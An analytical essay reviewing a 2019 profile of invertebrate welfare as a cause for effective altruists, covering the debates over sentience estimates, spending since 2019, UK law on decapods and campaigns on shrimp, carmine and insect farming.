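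Nick Laing, a critic of the project, argues in the comments on Grilo's earlier forum post, *Debate* (2025), that the project's method pushes the figures up because it guarantees a fairly high score to any creature that shrinks from harm. Fischer answers that some of the models give a high score only to animals with many of the traits. For example, he says, if a nematode has a 0.5% chance of being sentient and probably has 5 of 80 traits, its welfare range would be 0.027% of a human's. Laing redoes the calculation with the project's own 6.8% chance of sentience and gets 0.37%. Even a figure that small could produce a large total, because there are about a sextillion nematodes.

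### Mites and nematodes first?

Grilo does that multiplication in *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?*, assuming that an animal's welfare varies with the square root of its neuron count, so that an animal with 100 times as many neurons counts 10 times as much. The total welfare of soil ants, termites, mites, springtails and nematodes then comes out about 3.5 million times that of farmed shrimp. Even if animals with fewer neurons than a shrimp get no weight, the total for soil ants and termites alone is still about 24,000 times that for farmed shrimp. So if Schukraft is right that vast numbers can outweigh a low chance of sentience, soil animals seem to outrank every other invertebrate cause.

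Counting soil animals has strange consequences for other causes. People saved by health charities eat food grown on farmland, which Grilo believed supports fewer soil animals than the wild land it replaces. In *Debate* he estimated that the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell benefit soil animals 87,600 times as much as they benefit people. The estimate assumed that soil animals have such bad lives that they are better off not existing, a judgement he held with little confidence. By November 2025 he wrote that he had little idea whether any change in land use helped or harmed them, and he recommended research. In the comments he conceded that he had understated the uncertainty in comparing one species with another.

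Schukraft's footnote does not answer this argument. Nematodes have around 300 neurons each, so if we give them a 1% chance of being conscious, a sextillion of them would be worth about 30 trillion rodent-like vertebrates, far more than all the birds. He sets nematodes aside because there is little evidence that they are conscious, but he meant the footnote to show that animals can matter even when such evidence is weak.

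Fischer and Duffy replied to Grilo that they had never meant their models for such simple animals. Duffy said the 6.8% for nematodes depended heavily on her own "off-the-cuff" decision to read "probably not" as 10–35%, and that she now favored lower figures. Grilo pointed out that the project had given silkworms 8.2%, hardly more than nematodes, and asked why its methods should cover one and not the other. Duffy said that Fischer had included juvenile insects to see what the model implied, without really believing it applied to them, and that the book covers fewer species. These doubts make the lower end of the 2023 list hard to use.

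Fischer (2025) went further in the comments on his own post, *To a first approximation, all farmed animals are bugs*, which argues for funding basic science on farmed invertebrates. Replying to Grilo, he said that the evidence about most arthropods was too sparse for even rough probabilities of sentience, and that the inputs to such calculations were "guesses stacked on guesses". He preferred to start with well-studied insects, where precautions could bring real improvements and build up the science needed to understand smaller animals.

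Grilo answered that comparisons between shrimp and human welfare are guesses of the same kind, so the objection would equally favour sticking to vertebrates. Fischer strongly agreed that the evidence for such comparisons was just as sparse, and said he had always taken the project's numbers less seriously than other people did. If he is right, Schukraft's footnote can't support a ranking either. But it can still show that someone who dismisses arthropods must be extremely confident that they feel nothing or that their feelings hardly count.

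### Long odds

Some people would reject the expected value calculation even if its probabilities were reliable. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. If the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has positive expected value, however unlikely the story is. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and many take it as a sign that expected value is a poor guide when probabilities are tiny. In *Debate*, Laing puts the chance that the smallest soil animals are sentient below 0.01% and ignores it for this reason. That is also the credence at which Schukraft's arthropods are worth as much as a trillion birds, so on Laing's view the footnote's argument fails at the credence that gives its most striking result.

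Grilo objects that any such cut-off is arbitrary, and that rounding a small probability down to zero means ignoring the animals however many there are. He adds that people wear seat belts on short trips, although the risk of dying in a crash is only a few in a billion per kilometre. But that risk becomes substantial over a lifetime of driving, whereas whether nematodes feel anything is a single fact, and if they don't, no number of donations will help them.

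A donor might also care about the chance of making any difference. At a 1% credence that arthropods can suffer, money spent on them has at least a 99% chance of helping nobody, while money spent on hens goes to animals that almost everyone agrees can suffer. A donor who understands expected value may still prefer the hens, because they think doing some good for certain is worth more than a remote chance of doing a great deal.

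Donations to research are less likely to help because more things have to go right. If crabs have a 40% chance of being sentient, a study has a 10% chance of finding something useful, and somebody has a 10% chance of acting on it successfully, a donor who funds the study has a 0.4% chance of helping any crab. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a cautious donor could accept that crabs probably matter as much as Schukraft supposes and still fund something else.

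A donor can also reject the footnote but still agree with Schukraft about the budget. Although Fischer distrusts such calculations, he suggests in *Caring about bugs isn't weird* (2025) that invertebrates might get at most 10% of the money spent on animals in the near term, partly because the organisations involved could not yet use more. That is over ten times the share Schukraft found in 2019.

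## How little was spent and what could be done

Schukraft estimates that effective altruists spent $150,000 to $300,000 on invertebrates, based mostly on two budgets. In a note to the profile, he puts Rethink Priorities' spending at about $70,000 a year. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies the welfare of animals in nature, expected to spend roughly $85,000 on invertebrate research in 2019, and another $50,000 to $70,000 on work that might help such research later. The two budgets total $155,000, or $205,000 to $225,000 with the less direct work included.

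To estimate total spending on animals, he started with the nearly $28 million in animal welfare grants that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, recommended in 2018. He assumed that this was between half and two-thirds of the total, which would then be $42 million to $56 million. The lowest and highest shares are therefore:

$150,000 ÷ $56,000,000 = 0.27%

$300,000 ÷ $42,000,000 = 0.71%

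Schukraft gives no source for his assumption about Open Philanthropy's share, but even if Open Philanthropy had supplied all the money, invertebrates would have received at most about 1% of it.

The estimate leaves out groups outside the movement. PETA campaigned against eating crustaceans and wearing silk, and dozens of conservation charities looked after bees, butterflies and dragonflies. Schukraft doubts that the conservation charities should count, because they may value insects only because they pollinate crops or look beautiful.

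### Room for more money

Schukraft didn't want donors to give tens of millions of dollars to the cause, because nobody knew which invertebrates could suffer, what their lives were like or how the public would react to a campaign for them, and very few people were trying to find out. He compared it to buying mosquito nets today when the ship that will deliver them won't be ready for a hundred years. But he counted this limit on useful spending in the cause's favour, calling invertebrate welfare "a steal" because a small sum would pay for everything useful that anyone could do in the near term.

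A low price limits what a donor can lose, but whether a donation is a bargain depends on what it buys. In 2019 it mostly bought research, and if that research succeeded, helping the animals would cost far more. The argument from low cost is therefore strongest for a funder who expects to give more later.

### Spending since 2019

The best recent figures come from a survey of groups that help animals farmed or caught for food. Driscoll (2025), in *State of the Movement 2024*, reports that 211 organisations spent $259.6 million on this work in their latest financial year. Her invertebrate categories add up to about $5.6 million, or 2.2% of the total.

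| Animals | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | $2,566,051 | 0.99% |
| Farmed crustaceans, bivalves and snails | $1,815,769 | 0.70% |
| Wild-caught crustaceans, bivalves and snails | $667,266 | 0.26% |
| Wild-caught octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | $417,207 | 0.16% |
| Farmed insects | $134,571 | 0.05% |

This isn't directly comparable with Schukraft's percentage, because the survey covers the whole farmed animal movement and leaves out insects in the wild. It also understates the total, because organisations reported another $18.5 million under general headings for aquatic animals, and some of that money must help shrimp. Even so, the table shows that advocates have spent most on the animals with the strongest evidence of sentience, and very little on the most numerous. Newer figures, from the survey behind Stray Dog Institute's *State of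 the Movement 2026*, are due by the end of the year.

Several organisations have started work since the profile appeared. The Shrimp Welfare Project provides farms with electrical stunners so that shrimp are unconscious when they die. Arthropoda, a foundation that funds insect welfare research, gave about $160,000 to seven studies in 2025, slightly more than Schukraft's lower estimate of the entire movement's spending in 2019. Wild Animal Initiative has also grown. It expected to spend $353,710 in 2019 and set a target of $4.1 million in its funding plans for 2026, though that target also covers work on vertebrates.

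Funding has been precarious. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, decided to withdraw from several fields. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* listed all invertebrate welfare, including farmed shrimp, among these fields. The Navigation Fund, another donor, agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, but other invertebrate projects had no secure funding.

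Schukraft's point about limited capacity still partly applies. In its late 2025 guidance for donors, Rethink Priorities wrote that too few people had the necessary skills and local contacts. In many of the main producing regions, someone would first have to recruit founders and set up an organisation.

### Five practical measures

Schukraft gives five examples of things people could do for invertebrates straight away. He doesn't estimate what any of them would cost.

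The first is to use less painful insecticides. Farmers will go on killing insects, but they might accept a product that kills faster, especially if someone paid them a little to switch. In 2019 Wild Animal Initiative was building a database of 255 insecticides and working out how each one kills. Ranking them by pain is much harder, because it requires knowledge of insect experience that the field lacks. In the second of her three "Next Steps" posts for Rethink Priorities, Waldhorn also looked at methods that prevent insects from breeding. Farmers can flood a field with a female moth's scent so that males can't find a mate, or release sterilised males, a technique that has worked against screw-worm flies and other pests for some sixty years. More recent insect projects that Wild Animal Initiative describes include field tests of bee welfare and ways to measure frailty in wild insects. Ranking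 insecticides by pain would require measures of this kind.

A smaller measure is to put cheap nylon mesh over sticky traps, the glue-covered cards that fruit growers hang up to monitor flying pests. The traps also catch ladybirds, lacewings and occasionally lizards or small birds, which probably die slowly. The mesh keeps many of these animals out, but the pests still die on the glue, and each ladybird or lacewing saved will go on to eat many other insects. Waldhorn endorsed the idea in November 2019, but no later post in the series is devoted to it.

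Bans on boiling crustaceans alive have made the most progress. New Zealand has had one since 1999 and Switzerland since 2018. Kitchens and processors can instead use an electric stunner such as the Crustastun, which disables the animal's nervous system within half a second and kills it within ten seconds. But Australia's RSPCA wanted more research before it would call any method humane. Schukraft thought a ban across the European Union would spare billions of animals. His estimate is probably too high if most of them are prawns that die before they reach Europe.

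In the United Kingdom, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognised decapods and cephalopods as sentient. Recognition alone does not forbid any method of killing. As Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, explains, the other laws don't match:

| UK law | Crabs, lobsters and shrimps | Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Covered | Covered |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Not covered | Not covered |
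| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Not covered | Covered |
| Welfare of Animals at the Time of Killing Regulations 2015 | Covered | Not listed as covered |

The killing regulations cover decapods but did not yet include detailed standards for each species. According to the EA Animal Welfare Fund's *July to December 2025* (2026), the charity Crustacean Compassion, to which the fund gave $137,000, still had such standards, with a ban on live boiling, as its main goal. Companies have acted faster than the government. More than two-thirds of those in the charity's annual ranking, which covers companies that sell 90% of the decapods in British shops, have adopted welfare policies where none existed before.

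On 26 November 2026, Veit and 125 other academics and professionals published an open letter to ministers. They asked the government to bring the older laws into line with the Sentience Act and to set up a clear process for deciding when evidence about other animals justifies a formal review. Ministers can already add animals to the Act, but they have no set procedure for deciding when to consider it. This matters most for insects, because even strong new evidence about them might go unread.

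The fourth measure is a campaign against carmine, a red dye made from cochineal insects and used in yogurt, sweets and lipstick. Producers seem to boil or bake the insects alive. Schukraft estimates that production uses roughly 16 billion insects a year, based on 80,000 insects per kilogram and annual production of over 220 tons. Brian Tomasik's estimate is 120 billion. Animal Ethics' *The exploitation of invertebrates in numbers* attributes about 90% of the invertebrate deaths it counts to carmine and shrimp fishing.

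Carmine substitutes made from tomatoes, beetroot and berries already exist, and companies can switch quickly. In March 2012 a vegetarian website reported that Starbucks was colouring its strawberry Frappuccinos with carmine. Thirty-six days later, after bad publicity, the company said it would stop. But Schukraft expects such campaigns to work because people dislike the idea of eating crushed bugs, and the same disgust is one reason people care so little about insects. There is also little evidence about cochineal insects specifically. They are true bugs, which are not among the six orders that Gibbons and colleagues reviewed in 2022.

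Schukraft's last suggestion is to stop insect farming before it grows. He thought campaigners could use public disgust here too, and that pressure in 2019 might spare trillions of animals from an industry that would later be much harder to stop. A commenter called Tobias pointed out that farmers also raise insects to feed other animals, and that shoppers who would never eat a cricket may not mind eating a chicken that was fed crickets. Schukraft agreed, and added that people also farm insects for pollination and pest control.

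By late 2025, according to Rethink Priorities, farmers were raising trillions of insects a year, but the industry's standards were still unsettled. Some advocates, such as Arthropoda, now fund research to improve conditions on the farms. Others try to keep the farms from opening. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our latest Movement Grant Recipients* includes $55,000 for one such group, the Society for the Protection of Insects, which lobbies for laws that would raise the industry's costs. This opposition could backfire if the farms that buy insect meal turned to other feed. Insect meal partly replaces fish, and the fishing industry already sells most of its krill catch as feed for farmed fish and shrimp, so farming fewer insects might lead to more krill being killed.

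### The research programme

Schukraft proposed several lines of research, and people have pursued most of them to some extent.

Schukraft wanted life histories, which record how long animals live, how many young they have and what kills them. Rethink Priorities had already published one on plant-eating insects, by an ecology professor. Life histories matter because nearly all the young of an insect that lays hundreds of eggs must die if its population is to stay stable, and how they die may determine whether the average life is worth living.

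Schukraft suggested an experiment on public opinion. Researchers would ask one group about ladybirds, a second about an unnamed animal described by a list of abilities, and a third about ladybirds after telling them of those abilities. The differences would show how much prejudice against a familiar insect affects people's judgement, and whether information can change it. Rethink Priorities later polled Americans, and about half to two-thirds said insects can feel pain. But polls may not predict what people will do. In the third of her "Next Steps" posts for Rethink Priorities, Waldhorn cites a survey in which almost half of Americans wanted to ban slaughterhouses, although only 5% call themselves vegetarian.

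Schukraft also wanted to add at least a dozen groups to the sentience table, including shrimps, snails, mussels, krill and farmed insects. Progress has been uneven, though Rethink Priorities later included shrimp and silkworms in its welfare ranges. A commenter who had studied honey bees advised Schukraft to read German papers from the 1950s to the 1980s. The commenter had found perhaps 20–40% of his own ideas already thoroughly explored there.

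Another request was for better population counts, and Rosenberg and colleagues supplied one for land arthropods in 2023.

The most useful proposal was to test painkillers and anti-anxiety drugs on invertebrates. If a painkiller makes an injured animal calmer, it may have relieved pain or merely dulled the animal's reflexes. Researchers can learn more by letting the animal choose whether to take the drug. If stressed animals consistently prefer food that contains an anti-anxiety drug, and unstressed ones don't, the drug is probably relieving something unpleasant. Schukraft knew of only one such study of a painkiller in an invertebrate, and none of an anti-anxiety drug. Birch and colleagues later made this kind of choice one of their criteria for sentience. In the first "Next Steps" post for Rethink Priorities, Waldhorn noted that if painkillers work on invertebrates, laboratories could start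 giving them to the animals they use.

Judging by the titles in the EA Forum sequence, Rethink Priorities followed the three "Next Steps" posts with studies of pest control, farmed insects, snails, managed honey bees and the scale of human impact on invertebrates. The last post recommends shrimp welfare. Within about a year, the series had moved from what invertebrates feel to how people affect them. These subjects are easier to study, and each involves human behavior that could change.

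### Does the research help any animals?

Schukraft considered the cause tractable because the research was feasible, and by that standard he was right. A stricter test is whether anyone uses the results to make animals' lives better.

The British law is the best evidence that they can. Parliament recognised decapods and cephalopods as sentient the year after Birch and colleagues reported strong evidence of their sentience to the government. Four years later, academics were still asking in the open letter for the protections that should have followed.

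Shrimp campaigns have produced results faster. The EA Animal Welfare Fund says that $290,000 in seed funding led six major European retailers, within ten months, to make welfare commitments covering billions of shrimp. Somebody still has to check that the retailers keep them. Direct evidence of pain in farmed shrimp was still thin at the time, so the campaigners did not wait for the research that Schukraft thought should come first. It is hard to say how much that research would have helped them.

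The Rethink Priorities co-chief executive who reviewed the profile in early 2022 saw much more momentum, but wrote that it "hasn't cashed out into anything that tangible". He predicted that the next two and a half years would bring several new non-profits and more money. He was largely right, but Good Ventures announced its withdrawal just as that period ended.

Schukraft's advice is also inconsistent about timing. He says advocates should have a firm grasp of the evidence before they campaign against the use of mealworms, crickets or cochineal insects, yet he recommends campaigning against insect farming and carmine now. There is a reasonable case for acting early on insect farming, since an established industry would be hard to dismantle if its animals turned out to suffer. But carmine is an old industry, and nothing suggests that it will be harder to replace in five years.

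Schukraft's advice on publicity has a similar problem, since he wants to raise awareness but fears the effects of a clumsy campaign. Waldhorn warns that people who feel pressured to change often do the opposite, as some smokers do when they read health warnings. Michael Greger, a physician and vegan advocate, argues that campaigns against honey hurt the vegan movement, because people who think it absurd to worry about bees become more likely to dismiss concern for cows and pigs. Waldhorn concludes that direct advocacy for invertebrates might be "actively counterproductive".

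Waldhorn's evidence is not very strong. Greger's claim rests on argument rather than experiment, and she notes that later studies failed to replicate the "backfire effect", in which people shown contrary facts hold their original belief more firmly. Crustacean Compassion openly campaigned on the ground that crabs and lobsters feel pain, and helped change the law, though ants may be a harder case. Schukraft's advice is safer if "awareness" means telling biologists and funders about the problem, which he also suggests doing through review articles and conference talks.

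Waldhorn prefers to persuade people by appealing to what they already care about. The makers of the Crustastun tell chefs that stunned lobster tastes better, and a gentler insecticide might sell because pests have not become resistant to it. This approach avoids an argument about insect minds, but the animals could lose protection if people's reasons change. For example, a chef who stuns lobsters for the flavour may stop if another way of killing them makes them taste better.

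Ecological side effects are a more serious difficulty. If a gentle method reduces one insect population, a competing species may multiply and suffer just as much. Barriers and repellents don't poison insects, but the insects they keep off a crop may starve or be eaten by predators. Hollis Howe, who led the insecticide project, told Waldhorn that nobody knew whether those deaths were better than death by common insecticides. A commenter on the profile suggested planting wildflowers for hungry bees, but acknowledged that this might draw more insects into sprayed fields.

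Waldhorn replies that efforts to reduce human poverty also have unpredictable effects, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop them. But aid workers can ask people whether they are better off, whereas nobody can yet tell whether a typical insect's life is worth living. Until somebody can, the safest measures are those that change how animals die without changing how many there are, such as stunning lobsters before boiling them.
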